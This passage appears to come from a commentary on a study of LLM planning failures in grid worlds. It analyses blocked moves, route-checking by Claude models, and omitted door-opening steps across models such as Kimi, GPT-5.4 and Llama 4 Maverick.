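Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models simulate the world well enough to check a plan, and fail mainly at constructing one. If so, many broken plans would contain errors that the model could have caught. But high scores on the prediction task don't show that a model would notice a blocked move. As long as nothing blocks the agent, its final position depends only on its turns and steps, so the model can ignore the objects. The prediction grids also had at most 20 objects, while the planning grids had up to 180. On the largest grids, between 69 and 97 percent of the failed plans from the five models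 with reported figures contained a blocked move. Asking each model to predict the outcome of its own failed plans would be a fairer test.

One of Kimi's failed plans has 23 actions, nine of which are moves blocked by the same grey ball. The plan includes a straight run along the ball's row that doesn't account for the ball, so after the first blocked move, the remaining eight moves in that run were blocked too. The prompt gives the ball's position, which never changes, so the error didn't come from losing track of a change. Without the ball, the plan would have worked.

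The two Claude models write out their search for a route. They propose a path with one turn, check the list of objects for anything in the way, and shift the path if they find something. On the largest grids, Opus mentioned blocked cells 7.9 times per failed answer and 2.5 times per successful one. In one failed answer, it rejected several routes and then settled on one that it had only partly checked. Malek and colleagues think that keeping a record of rejected routes would help more than asking the model to check carefully, but they haven't tested this.

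In a third task, the models break a longer mission into steps such as going to an object, opening a door or picking something up. A program carries out the steps and adds any that are missing, so the first step it adds shows where the plan could no longer be carried out. No model wrote a complete plan for missions that needed ten or more steps. The first missing step in these missions was opening a door in about three quarters of cases, ranging from 46 percent for Kimi to 89 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

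The models usually opened the doors that the mission named and left out the others on the route. GPT-5.4, for instance, opened the red door named in its instructions but not the three other doors it had to pass through. Plan 2 in the three-block problem similarly leaves out putting C down, which the goal doesn't mention. The models may have left out some doors because of a misunderstanding, since a model could reasonably take "go next to the key" to include opening whatever is in the way.
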